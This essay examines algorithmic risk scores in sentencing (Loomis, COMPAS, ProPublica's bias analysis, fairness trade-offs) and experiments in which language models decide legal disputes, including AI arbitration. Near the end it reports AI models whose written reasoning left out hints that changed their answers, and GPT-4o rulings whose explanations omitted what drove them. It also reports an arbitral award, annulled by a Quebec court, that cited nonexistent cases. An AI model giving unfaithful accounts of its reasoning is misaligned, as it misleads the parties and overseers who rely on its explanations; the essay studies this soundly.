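Loomis's last complaint was about how COMPAS uses gender, which the two sides could not agree on because the method is secret. The state said that the program compares men with men and women with women, and that ignoring gender would misjudge both, since women reoffend less. The court accepted that using gender makes the scores more accurate, but in American law accuracy is not always enough to justify treating men and women differently. In 1976 the U.S. Supreme Court struck down an Oklahoma law that let women buy weak beer at 18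 and men only at 21, despite statistics about young men and drinking. That challenge relied on the right to equal protection, and Loomis had not made an equal protection claim.

### A factor that may not decide the case

All seven judges upheld the sentence, but they limited how courts may use COMPAS. A judge may use it to keep low-risk offenders out of prison, to help assess whether someone can live safely under supervision, and to set conditions such as drug tests. The court barred judges from using it to decide whether someone goes to prison or how severe the sentence is, or as the deciding factor in whether supervision would be safe. The judge must also give other reasons that justify the sentence on their own.

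Any report that contains a COMPAS score must now carry five warnings:

- Northpointe does not disclose how it calculates the scores.
- The scores can identify groups of high-risk offenders, but not a particular high-risk individual.
- Some studies suggest that COMPAS rates too many minority offenders as high risk.
- The scores compare offenders with a national sample, and nobody had yet checked them on Wisconsin's population.
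- Northpointe developed COMPAS for prison and probation staff, not for sentencing.

The Wisconsin State Public Defender's *SCOW upholds use of COMPAS at sentencing* (2016) notes that the developer of COMPAS says he did not design it for sentencing.

The limits are hard to apply in a close case. Suppose a judge would give a man probation if his score were low and prison if it were high. The score then decides whether he goes to prison. If the judge would give the same sentence either way, as Loomis's judge later said he would have, the score has no effect. The court may have meant only that a score isn't enough by itself to justify a sentence. But a judge who is torn between prison and probation already has other reasons for both, so on this reading the score can still decide whether the man goes to prison. Chief Justice Patience Roggensack wrote separately that judges may "consider" COMPAS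 but not "rely" on it, which doesn't tell a judge what to do in such a case.

### What individual consideration requires

The U.S. Supreme Court had already required courts to consider each offender individually before imposing a death sentence. In 1972 it had ruled against laws that let juries choose death without any standards. North Carolina responded by making death the automatic penalty for first-degree murder, and in *Woodson v. North Carolina* (1976) the Court overturned the sentences imposed under the new law. It held that respect for human dignity requires considering the character of the individual offender and the circumstances of the offence.

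North Carolina's law punished people for their own conduct, since only those convicted of murder could receive the sentence, but it made no allowance for differences between one murderer and another. Loomis's judge, by contrast, knew a good deal about him. Loomis objected to the judge also considering a risk score, because it came from other people's records.

*Woodson* doesn't forbid such an item, because it specifies what courts must consider without requiring them to ignore group data. On the same day, in *Jurek v. Texas*, the Supreme Court upheld a law that made juries decide whether a convicted murderer would probably be violent again. In 1991 the Court refused to extend *Woodson* to an adult's mandatory life sentence. Loomis therefore relied on Wisconsin law, in which individualised sentencing has long been a "cornerstone".

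### What a 60 per cent risk means

Most scores of this kind come from a similar procedure, which *Replicating the Violence Risk Appraisal Guide* describes for tools that predict violence.

1. Researchers follow a group of offenders after release and record who offends again.
2. They look for facts that go with reoffending and give each fact a weight.
3. They add up the weights for each person and sort the totals into bands.
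4. They use the share of people in a band who reoffended as the risk for any new person in that band.

The Violence Risk Appraisal Guide (VRAG) came from a study of 618 violent offenders at a Canadian psychiatric institution. Nobody in the lowest of its nine bands was violent again, while 41 of the 116 people in the fifth band (35 per cent) and all nine in the highest band were. COMPAS scores come from 137 questions, according to the news organisation ProPublica, and the formula takes account of education and employment. Wisconsin's corrections department warns that a young, unemployed man with an early first arrest and a history of breaking supervision rules will get a medium or high score for violence even if he has never been violent.

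Suppose 60 per cent of the people in a man's risk band reoffended. *A Commentary on Statistical Assessment of Violence Recidivism Risk* (Imrey and Dawid, 2015) describes two populations that would both produce this figure. In one, everyone has a 60 per cent chance of reoffending; in the other, 60 per cent of people are certain to reoffend and the rest never will. If we pick two people at random from either population, the chance that both reoffend is 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36, that exactly one does is 0.48, and that neither does is 0.16. Because these probabilities are the same for both populations, no amount of such data can show which population is real.

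Researchers could tell an offender's own risk from the average for similar people if they could observe the same person many times, as they can with migraines. But they can't release each offender five times under the same conditions and count how often he reoffends. Imrey and Dawid therefore call the figure from a risk score an "individualized" risk, meaning the average for people who share certain recorded facts, and distinguish it from an individual risk that belongs to one offender alone.

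A judge who knows only the man's risk band should still act as if his risk were 60 per cent. But if the band contains both higher-risk and lower-risk people, a hearing might bring out facts about him that show which group he belongs to.

The figure also depends on which facts the designers chose to include. Suppose the band contains 100 people, 50 of whom have steady jobs. Of those 50, 20 reoffend, as do 40 of the other 50. The rate for the band is 60 per cent, but for a man with a steady job it is 40 per cent. Both figures are accurate, and he has good reason to ask for the second if the score ignores employment.

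### The dispute over margins of error

Some psychologists thought they could show mathematically that such scores are useless for individuals. In 2007 Stephen Hart, Christine Michie and David Cooke published margins of error for the VRAG and another score. Later that year they defended the approach against critics in *Authors' reply*, where they observed that courts use these scores to make life-and-death decisions about individuals and asked how precise the estimates are in a single case.

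They used a standard formula, published by the statistician Edwin Wilson in 1927, for the uncertainty in a percentage. If a share *p* of *n* people reoffended, the 95 per cent interval runs between the two values of

*(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1−p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)*

where *z* is 1.96. For the 116 people in the VRAG's fifth band, the interval is 27 to 44 per cent. To get a margin for one person, Hart and colleagues kept *p* at 35 per cent and set *n* to 1. The interval then ran from 3 to 91 per cent, and they concluded that the results were virtually meaningless for individuals.

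Imrey and Dawid showed that this calculation is a mistake. Wilson's formula describes a sample that somebody could observe, but one person either reoffends or doesn't, so a sample of one can't have a reoffending rate of 35 per cent. The formula also still estimates the rate for the group when *n* is reduced. The data contain only one outcome for each person, so they don't show how risk varies between people in the same band. A margin of error for individual risk is therefore impossible to calculate, rather than wide.

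Even a precise risk would not make the outcome predictable. We know that a coin has a 50 per cent chance of landing tails, but we can't say how the next toss will land. Imrey and Dawid point out that if someone had a 50 per cent chance of attempting murder within a week, we would at least consider doing something about it. They add that anyone who insists on a narrow margin for each individual must reject every other way of assessing risk too, including a psychiatrist's opinion.

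The statistical objection therefore fails, but Loomis's complaint did not depend on it. He could accept that the rate for his risk band was exactly right and still object to a sentence that took it into account. Imrey and Dawid allow for this objection. They write that a group's rate may seem less appropriate for resolving a particular case than a clinician's judgement of the person, and that two sound scores may put the same person in different bands with no objective reason to prefer either.

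### ProPublica's figures and Northpointe's answer

Two months before the *Loomis* ruling, ProPublica reported that COMPAS was biased against black defendants. It had obtained scores from Broward County, Florida, where courts used them mainly before trial. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* describes how the reporters matched the scores to criminal records and checked who was arrested for a new offence within two years. They counted scores of 5 or more as higher risk.

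| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Higher-risk score, among those not arrested again | 45% | 23% |
| Low score, among those arrested again | 28% | 48% |
| Arrested again, among those with a higher-risk score | 63% | 59% |

A black defendant who was not arrested again was thus about twice as likely as a white one to have had a higher-risk score. Northpointe answered with the kind of comparison in the last row. A higher-risk score meant roughly the same chance of another arrest whatever the defendant's race, so a judge had no reason to read it differently for black and white defendants.

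*ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) later found a data processing error that had inflated the overall rate of reoffending from 36.2 to 45.1 per cent. Correcting it also changes the percentages in the last row, but has little effect on the error rates in the first two rows, on which ProPublica based its complaint.

The same data gave some support to the Wisconsin court's argument about gender. Broward County did not use Northpointe's separate test for women. Among people with high scores there, 47.5 per cent of women reoffended, compared with 61.2 per cent of men. A judge who took a woman's high score to mean the same as a man's would have overestimated her risk.

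### Why both sides could be right

ProPublica and Northpointe were using different definitions of fairness, and a score can rarely satisfy both when two groups reoffend at different rates. In an invented example with two score levels, 60 per cent of people with a high score reoffend, as do 20 per cent of those with a low score. These rates are the same in both groups, so the score is equally well calibrated for each.

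| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| High scores | 75 people, 45 reoffend | 25 people, 15 reoffend |
| Low scores | 25 people, 5 reoffend | 75 people, 15 reoffend |
| Share who reoffend | 50% | 30% |
| High score, among those who do not reoffend | 30 of 50 (60%) | 10 of 70 (14%) |
| Low score, among those who reoffend | 5 of 50 (10%) | 15 of 30 (50%) |

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that the gap follows from an equation. Let *p* be the share of a group who reoffend, *V* the share of high scorers who reoffend, *M* the share of reoffenders whom the score misses, and *F* the share of non-reoffenders who get a high score. Then

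*F = (p ÷ (1 − p)) × ((1 − V) ÷ V) × (1 − M)*

If *V* and *M* are the same for both groups, *F* must be larger in the group with the larger *p*, unless the score produces no false alarms or catches no reoffenders. For example, if the score missed 10 per cent of reoffenders in group B, as it does in group A, the false alarm rate in group B would rise from 14 to 26 per cent, still far below group A's 60 per cent.

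In *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016), Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan proved a more general result for scores with any number of levels. A short version of the argument uses average scores.

1. Let *x* be the average score of the people in a group who reoffend and *y* the average score of those who do not.
2. If the score is calibrated, the average score of the whole group equals its rate of reoffending, so *p = px + (1 − p)y*.
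3. Rearranging gives *y = (1 − x) × p ÷ (1 − p)*.
4. Suppose two groups have the same *x* and the same *y* but different values of *p*. The equation can hold for both only if *x* is 1 and *y* is 0.

Scores can satisfy all the conditions only if prediction is perfect, meaning every reoffender gets a 1 and everyone else gets a 0, or if the groups reoffend at equal rates. The result also applies to human judges if they estimate risks.

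In Chouldechova's version of the Broward data, 51 per cent of black defendants and 39 per cent of white defendants reoffended, so a score that met Northpointe's standard had to produce unequal errors. The unequal errors therefore don't prove that the formula is faulty, but this doesn't show that the score is fair, because the rates count arrests rather than crimes. Suppose 50 people out of 100 in each of two neighbourhoods commit a new crime, and the police catch 40 in one and 30 in the other. A score calibrated to arrests will rate the first neighbourhood as riskier, although its people behaved no worse.

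The proof also does not settle what a court owes to an individual. Setting a separate cut-off score for each race to equalise error rates would raise the same problem in sentencing as in bail decisions.

### Does all judgement generalise?

The legal philosopher Frederick Schauer thought that people overstate the difference between individual and statistical judgement. In *Profiles, Probabilities, and Stereotypes* (2003), he argued that apparently individual assessments also depend on generalisations. A judge who sees that Loomis has often broken the terms of his parole, and concludes that he would probably do it again, is relying on a belief about how people with similar records behave. A jury that considers the defendant as an individual, as *Woodson* requires, also relies on a generalisation when it treats his tears as a sign of remorse.

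Schauer's argument shows that COMPAS isn't objectionable simply because it generalises, but not that every generalisation is acceptable. Schauer thought that we sometimes have good reason not to use an accurate generalisation, especially about race, because people tend to give it too much weight and because using it can add to an existing injustice. Some generalisations are also easier for a defendant to respond to than others. Loomis could explain a parole violation to the judge, but not why strangers with similar answers had reoffended.

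In his 2011 article "We Are All Different", the Danish philosopher Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen considered what a right to be treated as an individual could mean if all evidence is partly statistical. He suggested that we treat someone as an individual when we use all the relevant information that is reasonably available, whether or not it is statistical. The Wisconsin court reasoned similarly when it said that COMPAS helps to individualise a sentence by giving the judge more information. On this view, a judge wrongs the defendant by looking only at the score or by refusing to look at a useful one.

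This account fits Bentham's calculus well, since more information usually leads to better estimates. But it means that adding a person's sex or race to a score makes their treatment more individual whenever it improves the prediction. Most people who ask a court to treat them as individuals want it to give such traits little or no weight.

The American legal scholar Benjamin Eidelson's account of individuality explains why. In *Discrimination and Disrespect* (2015), he connects individuality with autonomy, a person's ability to shape his own life. To treat people as individuals, he says, we have to give reasonable weight to evidence of how they have used that ability, and we must not judge their future choices in a way that belittles their capacity to choose. Loomis's parole violations are evidence of this kind, but his sex is not, and neither were the sex and rank that Bentham's judge used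 as signs of a thief's feelings.

On Eidelson's account, a court may consider some facts a person did not choose, as long as they don't crowd out what he has made of his life. If a man with a high score has held a job for a year and stopped seeing his old friends, a judge who takes this seriously can treat him as an individual even after seeing the score. Of these accounts, this seems the most useful to a court, because it gives the defendant something to say in reply. A secret formula makes the account harder to apply, since neither the defendant nor the judge can tell how much the score already reflects the defendant's own choices.

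### Punishing what somebody might do

Suppose two men steal similar cars in similar circumstances, and each deserves two years in prison. The first is in a risk band where 60 per cent reoffend, the second in one where 20 per cent do. If the judge adds a year to the first man's sentence because of his score, that man serves the year for a crime he has not committed. Out of a hundred men like him, forty will serve the extra year although they would not have reoffended. The objection would hold even if the prediction were perfect, because it still would not show that the man deserves more for stealing this car.

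The Wisconsin Supreme Court accepted part of this objection. It noted that the four purposes of a sentence are deterrence, rehabilitation, retribution and keeping offenders away from the public, while COMPAS deals only with treatment needs and the risk of reoffending. It called using a score to set the length of a sentence "a poor fit". It also quoted the psychologists John Monahan and Jennifer Skeem, who wrote that predictions should not give offenders "more time than they morally deserve".

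A defendant's youth would lengthen a sentence based on risk but shorten one based on blame. ProPublica found that defendants under 25 were 2.5 times as likely as middle-aged ones to get a higher-risk score, after allowing for their records and other differences. Judges have long treated youth as a reason for leniency, because young people are less mature.

Bentham could not object on grounds of desert, and his calculus would approve the extra year if it prevented enough crime.

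One possible compromise is to let desert set the maximum sentence and use the risk score only to reduce it. Both car thieves could then get up to two years, and the one with the lower risk might get probation. The other would serve no more than he deserves, though he could fairly complain that someone who did the same thing got probation. His complaint would be stronger if his score was high because he was poor or unemployed.

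### Sentencing scores since *Loomis*

Many states already used such scores when the Wisconsin court ruled. Kentucky required sentencing judges to consider them, and Washington required the same when a score was available. The U.S. Supreme Court declined to hear Loomis's appeal in 2017, which left the Wisconsin ruling in place. *Algorithmic Injustice*, a law journal article, argues that the Wisconsin court failed to protect Loomis's right to due process.

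Courts and legislatures elsewhere have mostly restricted scores without banning them. In *Ewert v. Canada* (2018), the Supreme Court of Canada held that the prison service had broken its statutory duty by using several scores, including the VRAG, on Indigenous prisoners without checking that the scores worked for that group. Pennsylvania introduced a sentencing score in 2020, mainly to show judges when they should get more information about an offender. Since February 2025, the European Union has banned AI systems that use only profiling or personality traits to predict whether someone will commit a crime. The ban exempts systems that support a human assessment already based on facts linked to a crime, so it probably would not cover every score that relies on a criminal record.

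Virginia has tried something close to the compromise. Since the early 2000s, its judges have seen a risk score for certain nonviolent offenders whom the sentencing guidelines would send to prison, so that judges can consider alternatives for those with the lowest risk. In "Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans" (2024), Megan Stevenson and the economist Jennifer Doleac found that sentences became shorter for people with low scores and longer for people with high ones, although the programme was meant to keep people out of prison. Stevenson and Doleac found no robust evidence that reoffending fell, and judges seemed to use the scores less over time.

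Part of the explanation in Virginia was that judges kept giving young offenders lighter sentences despite their high risk scores. The judges may have known the risk and thought that a 19-year-old deserved less punishment, but a researcher who looked only at reoffending would count many of those sentences as prediction errors.

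## Language models asked to decide legal disputes

A Virginia judge who thought a 19-year-old deserved less punishment could disregard the risk score, because the score was only advisory. Researchers have since tested programs whose output is the ruling itself. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2026) gave GPT-4o a war-crimes appeal that 31 American federal judges had already decided in an experiment. When GPT-4o had been forced to choose between lives in different countries, its choices had seemed to favour some nationalities.

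### One appeal for judges, students and a model

The appeal is based on the real case of Momčilo Perišić, the head of the Yugoslav army's general staff, who supplied a Serb force that attacked Muslim civilians in the wars of the 1990s. An international tribunal convicted him in 2011 of aiding and abetting the force's crimes. In 2013 the tribunal's appeals chamber overturned the conviction because the prosecution had not proved that he "specifically directed" his help toward the crimes. The legal issue is whether the law requires such proof.

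In *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought*, Spamann and Klöhn (2016) asked the judges to decide a version of this appeal within an hour. They varied the precedent and the defendant. The precedent held either that specific direction is unnecessary, which supports the conviction, or that it is necessary, which supports reversal. The defendant was either Ante Horvat, a Croat who regretted the violence and later helped lead a reconciliation commission, or Borislav Vuković, a Serb who ridiculed the tribunal and showed no remorse.

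The precedent had no detectable effect on the judges' decisions, but the rates at which they upheld the two defendants' convictions differed by 45 per cent. Law professors had predicted that the precedent would matter more than the defendant. In *Can Law Students Replace Judges in Experiments of Judicial Decision-Making?*, Spamann and Klöhn (2023) repeated the experiment with 91 law students, who responded to the precedent and not to the defendant.

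GPT-4o received the facts, the statute and both sides' briefs word for word. The trial judgment was about 164,000 words, more than the model could process, so Posner and Saran first had GPT-4o summarise the judgment and the precedent. They ran each of the four versions 25 times, with a setting that lets the answers vary. The table shows how often each group upheld the conviction.

| Defendant | Precedent supports | GPT-4o | Judges | Students |
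|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horvat (remorseful) | Conviction | 100% | 40% | 91% |
| Horvat (remorseful) | Reversal | 80% | 83% | 60% |
| Vuković (unrepentant) | Conviction | 96% | 100% | 92% |
| Vuković (unrepentant) | Reversal | 72% | 88% | 61% |

The clearest difference is in the first row. With the precedent against him, Horvat lost every appeal before the model but won six out of ten before the judges.

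Posner and Saran's conclusion that GPT-4o applies precedent correctly seems generous. The model upheld 98 per cent of convictions when the precedent supported conviction and 76 per cent when it supported reversal, so its rulings matched the precedent in only 61 of the 100 runs. Posner and Saran suspect a bias toward upholding convictions, since most real appeals fail. The precedents were also persuasive rather than binding, so a judge could properly depart from them.

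The judges' figures are even less reliable, because each row contains only six to ten judges and one changed vote would move a figure by at least ten points. The small samples may explain why the judges upheld Horvat's conviction more often when the precedent favoured him. The two defendants differ in nationality as well as remorse, so nobody can tell which difference the judges responded to.

Someone who wants courts to consider a person's circumstances can still disagree with the judges here. Horvat worked for reconciliation after the war, which would be a good reason for a shorter sentence but has little bearing on whether he had helped an army commit crimes.

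Posner and Saran nevertheless doubt that the model was the better judge. They argue that it decided much as the students did, and that few people think students judge better than professionals. But experienced judges can be better than students at most of their work and still be too easily swayed by a defendant's apology. Posner and Saran also defend the "realist" view that judges keep the law tolerable by departing from rules that would produce bad results. That defence applies here only if freeing Horvat was a good result, and the experiment gives no reason to think it was.

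### Prompts for mercy

Posner and Saran then tried to make GPT-4o decide more like the judges by telling it to consider how sympathetic the defendant was, because real judges often do. Horvat still fared no better than Vuković. The model would mention Horvat's later work for reconciliation but dismiss it, writing in one ruling that it "does not negate his culpability".

Posner and Saran also tried prompting GPT-4o with different legal philosophies. They used a 1949 story by Lon Fuller about trapped cave explorers who kill and eat one of their party, in which five fictional judges disagree about whether this was murder. After reading the story, GPT-4o predicted that two of the five would reverse Horvat's conviction, one for moral reasons and one for practical ones. But when they told the model to apply each judge's philosophy itself, it upheld the conviction every time. Asked to be a legal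 realist, it still applied the precedent, citing the needs of international justice.

None of these prompts told the model to maximise total welfare. The instruction to be pragmatic came closest, and it had no effect. This is another reason to doubt that preferences measured in a survey predict how a model will decide a case.

GPT-4o's answers depended on which defendant it had read about under only one prompt, in which Posner and Saran asked it to act as a legal scholar and say whether the trial court was right. They say that this brought the model closer to the human judges. By their own description, however, the model approved the sympathetic defendant's conviction more often, the reverse of what the judges did. Because the effect appeared under no other prompt and went in an unexpected direction, it looks more like instability in the model's answers than mercy.

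Six other models gave mixed results. Most, including Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which could read every document in full, followed the precedent regardless of the defendant's character. Meta's Llama 4 Scout favoured the sympathetic defendant. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 tended to go against the precedent at one randomness setting and followed it at another. Posner and Saran suggest that summarising had removed the signs of remorse from GPT-4o's materials, so that models with the full text could respond to them. That explanation is doubtful, because those signs were in the facts and the briefs, which GPT-4o received unchanged.

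### A car accident and a cap on damages

Because war-crimes appeals are rare, Posner and Saran (2026) used an ordinary dispute in *Silicon Formalism*. They repeated an experiment that Klerman and Spamann (2022) had run with 61 federal judges in *Law Matters -- Less Than We Thought*. In the case, Beatrice Parker is severely injured in a car driven by her friend Gary Rodgers. Her damages for pain, scarring and loss of enjoyment of life come to $750,000. Nebraska law would award her the full amount, while Kansas law, as it stood at the time of the experiment, would cap the award at $250,000. The judge only has to decide which state's law applies.

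In some versions the case is in Wyoming, where a fixed rule requires courts to apply the law of the place where the accident happened. In others it is in South Dakota, where a looser standard calls for the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the case. Klerman and Spamann took this to mean the state where both friends lived. They also varied where the accident happened and which friend was more likeable.

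| Who decided | Share of decisions that followed the law |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 100% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92% |
| GPT-4o | 90% |
| o4-mini | 79% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 75% |
| 61 federal judges | 52% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 50% |
| GPT-4.1 | 50% |

GPT-5 gave the expected answer in all 200 runs, and likeability made no significant difference to the judges or to any model.

Of the 29 supposed errors behind the judges' low score of 52 per cent, 26 occurred under the South Dakota standard, which Posner and Saran themselves think allows more than one answer. The published figures imply that 13 judges had the clear Wyoming rule and 10 of them followed it, so the gap between GPT-5 and the judges under that rule is three people. The other 48 judges had the South Dakota standard, and only 22 of them chose the state where the friends lived. One judge applied Kansas law because the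 accident, the car rental and the medical treatment were all in Kansas, which is a respectable argument.

Many of the judges seem to have wanted Parker to be compensated in full. They applied the cap in 31 per cent of cases, although the expected answers required it in 46 per cent. Posner and Saran read this as an attempt to do justice to an injured woman, and note that fourteen state supreme courts have struck down similar caps. The Kansas Supreme Court struck down its state's cap in 2019.

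GPT-5 is closer to Bentham's obedient judge than anything in the earlier cases. It applied the cap when the law required it, regardless of the effect on Parker. Bentham also gave his judge a duty to suspend a harmful ruling and propose an amendment to the legislature, but the experiment allowed only two answers, Kansas or Nebraska. A court could easily add a third answer to the prompt. The model would then have to recognise when a rule does harm, and GPT-4o's attempt at legal realism isn't encouraging, because it used policy only to justify the rule.

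### The AI arbitrator

Arbitration is a private process in which the parties to a dispute agree that a neutral person will settle it. The American Arbitration Association (AAA), one of the main organisations that run such cases, launched an "AI Arbitrator" in November 2025 for construction disputes that have two parties and need no witnesses. The American Arbitration Association's *AAA-ICDR to Launch AI-Native Arbitrator, Transforming Dispute Resolution* says that its developers trained it on more than 1,500 construction awards. A case goes through these steps, according to the American Arbitration Association's *AI Arbitrator* page:

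1. Each party submits its arguments, evidence and legal authorities.
2. The program summarises them, and the parties correct the summaries.
3. The program writes an account of the whole case, with a timeline and the main issues, and the parties comment on it.
4. The program prepares summaries of the key issues, which a human arbitrator edits, and then analyses each issue. The arbitrator can send the program feedback on the analyses.
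5. The program drafts an award. The arbitrator revises it and issues the final version.

The parties never see the analyses in step 4 or the draft in step 5. Suppose a subcontractor claims $40,000 for extra concrete, and the contractor says it never approved the work. The contractor can correct a summary that gives the wrong date for an email, but if the analysis treats that email as approval, the contractor finds out only when it loses.

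The AAA says that the process takes 20 to 25 per cent less time and costs at least 35 per cent less than an ordinary arbitration on documents. It was already quoting these figures in October 2025 as results of "early testing", and they do not come from completed cases. Quinn Emanuel's *The AI Arbitrator* (2026) reports that the program had produced no awards by March 2026, which the law firm attributes partly to the rule that both sides must agree to use it. Bloomberg Government's *Robot Arbitrators Spark Conflicts Over AI in Dispute Resolution* (2026) gives the AAA's estimate as 30 to 45 days instead of 60 to 75, which would save 40 to 50 per cent of the time.

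A party who loses in arbitration has little chance of overturning the award. Under the Federal Arbitration Act of 1925, a court can set aside an award if the arbitrator showed bias, committed misconduct or exceeded his powers, but it generally can't examine his reasoning. David Horton, a law professor whom Bloomberg Government interviewed, doubts that one invented citation would be enough to overturn an award.

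The AAA plans to extend the program to other kinds of cases. Courts are also interested in the technology. Law360's *AAA President Joining Clio To Lead Courts Expansion* reports that the AAA's chief executive, a former chief justice of Michigan, is leaving to run the courts business of Clio, an AI company.

### What the law allows

Some decision-makers have used language models without telling the parties. In *LaPaglia v. Valve*, a consumer alleged that an arbitrator had used ChatGPT to decide his case. A federal court in California dismissed his challenge in December 2025 for lack of jurisdiction, so it never ruled on the allegation.

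Quebec's Superior Court did reach the issue when it annulled an arbitral award in April 2026. The arbitrator had rejected a claim against a public health agency in August 2025. According to Gowling WLG's *Quebec court weighs in on AI use in arbitration*, his award cited five sources that did not exist (three court cases, an academic article and an arbitral award). It also cited a real decision that did not support his point. Mayer Brown's *Canadian Court Annuls Arbitral Award for Delegation to AI* (2026) calls this the first publicly reported case of its kind and sums up the ruling as allowing AI to assist with a decision but not to drive it. The court also set out guidelines, and BLG's *The Superior Court of Québec sets aside an arbitral award* (2026) notes that they extend to judges' decisions.

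It is hard to tell in practice whether a program assisted with a decision or determined it. Invented cases exposed the Quebec arbitrator's reliance on a program. If the program had cited real cases and reasoned badly from them, the award would have looked like any other weak award, and the parties would probably have had to accept it.

Secrecy is a problem in public courts as well. Mihalovich and Johnson (2026), in *Jueces de California están probando un nuevo asistente judicial con inteligencia artificial*, report that judges in California are testing an AI assistant and that people in court will not know whether a judge is using it to review their case. Under a 2025 state rule, courts that allow generative AI must require disclosure when a public document consists entirely of AI output. The rule does not cover an AI draft that a judge has edited. In January 2026, the California Senate passed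 a bill that would bar arbitrators from delegating decisions to generative AI.

In England and Wales, the judiciary's 2025 guidance makes judges personally responsible for anything issued in their name and advises them against using AI chatbots for legal analysis. Others want to give AI a larger role. *AI-Judicial Simulation* (Akdemir, Lim and colleagues, 2026) examines "simulated judgments", in which a model helps write the court's opinion while the human judge controls the decision and remains responsible for it.

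The European Union's AI Act has the most detailed rules. It classes systems as high-risk if they are meant to help a court research the facts and the law or apply the law to a case, and it includes similar systems for arbitration. It excludes purely administrative tools, such as those that remove names from judgments. Developers of high-risk systems must manage risks, check their data, keep records and make human oversight possible. An amendment has postponed these duties from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The Act's preamble adds that the final decision must remain a human activity. Because the high-risk category depends on a system's intended purpose, it fits a program built for courts much better than a general chatbot that a judge opens on his own computer.

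### Claims that nobody brings

The best argument for machine judgement concerns people who never reach a judge. Suppose a bricklayer has an 80 per cent chance of winning a $9,000 claim, worth $7,200 on average. If a case costs him $8,000, he will give up. If AI cuts the cost by 35 per cent, to $5,200, he can expect to come out $2,000 ahead. Critics who say he deserves a human judge have to explain who will pay for one. Bentham would have seen the value of cutting the cost, because he listed delay and expense among the evils of bad procedure.

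Lower costs might even justify some loss of accuracy. Suppose 1,000 people have good claims. Human arbitrators decide correctly 90 per cent of the time, but only 300 people can afford them, so 270 get what they are owed. A cheaper program is right 85 per cent of the time and 600 people can afford it, so 510 get what they are owed. The total favours the program, but if it replaced the human arbitrators, only 255 of the original 300 would get the right result, and 15 people would lose money so that others could gain.

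Letting people choose would protect those 15, and the AAA requires both sides to agree. But they can agree in advance, in the contract, and a bricklayer who needs the job will probably sign whatever clause the builder includes. The choice would protect him better if he made it after the dispute arose.

Supporters also expect machines to be consistent, and the evidence on this has changed quickly. When Posner and Saran reran the war-crimes appeal with the same settings, 24 of GPT-4o's 100 decisions came out differently. GPT-5 didn't vary in the accident case. Consistency is worth little without accuracy, though. GPT-4.1 got every South Dakota case right and every Wyoming case wrong, apparently because it always chose the state where the friends lived. If Wyoming's courts all used that model, every accident victim in this position would get the same wrong answer. An appeal to another copy of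 the model would have almost no chance of correcting the error, whereas an appeal to a second human judge has some chance because human judges make different mistakes.

### A hearing

People want more from a court than accuracy and low cost. The philosopher John Tasioulas, in "The Rule of Algorithm and the Rule of Law" (2023), argues that the debate about AI judges concentrates too much on whether their decisions conform to the law and neglects values in the process itself, including explainability, answerability and reciprocity. By reciprocity he means, roughly, that the judge and the person judged relate to each other as fellow human beings. Tasioulas doesn't rule out replacing judges with machines, but he argues that doing so has drawbacks that a count of correct decisions leaves out.

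A hearing shows how serious those drawbacks are in different cases. Two building companies arguing over an invoice mainly want their documents read properly, and a program that has them correct its summaries may do this more carefully than a tired arbitrator. The AAA could improve the process at little expense by showing the companies the analysis of the key issues before the arbitrator decides, since that is the part they most need to answer.

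A defendant facing prison usually wants an accurate reading of his file, but he also wants to explain himself to someone who understands shame, fear, or the loss of years of one's life. A model can process his statement and may give it more weight than a judge would. Whether this counts as hearing him depends partly on why he values being heard. If he values it for its own sake, and not for its effect on the sentence, a better-trained model would not help.

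In *Law's Judgement* (2017), the legal philosopher William Lucy defends the law's practice of judging people in the abstract, by common standards and with few excuses, because it treats them as equals. A naturally clumsy driver, for example, must still meet the standard of a reasonable person. On this view, it is a virtue that GPT-5's decisions did not depend on whether Parker or Rodgers was more likeable. But the argument supports abstract rules more than it supports having a language model apply them. If the point is to respect people as equals, it seems to matter that whoever applies the rules is capable of respect.

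### Reasons

A court that explains its decision lets the loser see why he lost and helps him to appeal. This works best if the reasons given are the ones that produced the decision, which is often not true of language models. In 2025 researchers at Anthropic added hints about the answer to test questions and selected the cases where the hint had changed a model's answer. In those cases, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its written reasoning only about 25 per cent of the time, and DeepSeek R1 about 39 per cent.

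When Posner and Saran had GPT-4o answer as a legal scholar, the defendant's character affected its conclusions, but its explanations never mentioned character. When they told the model to consider sympathy, the precedent no longer had any detectable effect, though 89 per cent of the rulings still cited it.

Human judges are no better at explaining their decisions. The defendant's character seems to have strongly affected the 31 judges, and none of them mentioned it either. Three wrote reasons for upholding the conviction and then recorded a reversal, a mistake GPT-4o never made. A critic who rejects machines for giving unreliable reasons therefore has to explain why the same objection doesn't apply to judges.

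If a model decided the case and Horvat lost, his lawyer could in principle ask the court to run it again a hundred times with only the nationality changed, and see whether the result changed. Nobody can do this with a judge, who would remember the first version. A defendant would probably learn more about why he lost from a right to such tests than from a right to a written explanation. The court would have to keep the exact model, settings and documents, and give his lawyer access to them.

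Posner and Saran point out that a model trained to imitate judges perfectly would reach decisions influenced by sympathy, then write opinions that cited only the law. They doubt that any democracy would accept this from a machine. It is less clear why democracies accept it from human judges, though one reason may be that until recently nobody could measure it.

### Someone to answer for the decision

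According to the American Arbitration Association's *Your Questions Answered About the AAA AI Arbitrator*, each award belongs to the human arbitrator, who is "ultimately responsible" for finding and correcting the program's mistakes. The losing party therefore knows who is responsible, but any further benefit depends on how carefully the arbitrator checks the program's work. The Quebec award also carried the name of a human arbitrator, who evidently had not looked up the cases it cited.

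The promised savings make careful reading less likely, because an arbitrator who checks every document behind a draft saves little time. Counting how often arbitrators change the drafts would help only a little, since an arbitrator who changes nothing may be careless or may have had good drafts. The AAA could test how well arbitrators review drafts by putting one serious mistake into each of 50 practice drafts. If they caught 45, parties would have some reason to trust the review, but if they caught 15, an arbitrator's signature would give parties very little assurance.

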